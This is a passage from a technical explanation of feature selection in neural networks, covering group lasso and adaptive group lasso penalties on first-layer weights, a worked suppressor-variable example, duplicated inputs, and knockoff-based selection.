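to the loss, where w_j is the column of W1 for input j. Weight decay uses the squared norm, whose slope vanishes as a column shrinks. The slope of the norm itself stays at λ, so a column remains at exactly zero if the gradient of the data loss with respect to it has length less than λ. Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, apply the penalty to the outgoing weights of every unit, which removes inputs and hidden units together. They report competitive performance with far smaller networks and fewer inputs.

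Dinh and Ho call a method consistent if the probability that it selects exactly the relevant inputs approaches one as the dataset grows. They knew of no such result for the plain group lasso in neural networks and warned that a strong penalty can also harm the selection of relevant inputs. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso (2020)* uses two rounds of training to avoid this. The first produces preliminary weights, and the second applies a weaker penalty to inputs whose columns of preliminary weights were large.

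These methods define relevance by the function, so keeping a suppressor is the correct result for them. In a linear model of the sensor example with a penalty on absolute weights, the solution is

b1 = 1 − 2λ and b2 = −(1 − 3λ)

for λ up to 1/3. At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and −0.7. The suppressor drops out only at λ = 1/3, when the prediction is x1/3 and 56 percent of the target's variance remains unexplained. A sparse first layer is therefore no evidence that the remaining inputs carry the signal.

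When an input is duplicated, the group lasso penalty is the same for many ways of dividing the weight between the two copies. If their columns are tw and (1 − t)w, with t between 0 and 1, the norms always add up to ‖w‖. *GRIP2* (2026) raises each norm to a power a between 0 and 1. With a = ½ and ‖w‖ = 1, the penalty is 1.41 for an equal division and 1 for a single copy, but the data don't determine which copy to keep.

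In a ReLU network, a penalty on the first layer alone can also become arbitrarily small without removing any input, because larger weights in the next layer can compensate for a smaller W1. *GRIP2* therefore adds ordinary weight decay to the later layers.

The same method gives the network a knockoff of every input, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no additional information about the target. An input counts as relevant only if its column is clearly larger than its knockoff's. This comparison provides the cutoff that column norms lack, but it tests whether an input adds information when all the others are known. In the sensor example, x2 adds information, so a knockoff method should select it. Neither of two exact copies adds information, so both count as irrelevant, even if they are the only inputs that predict the target.
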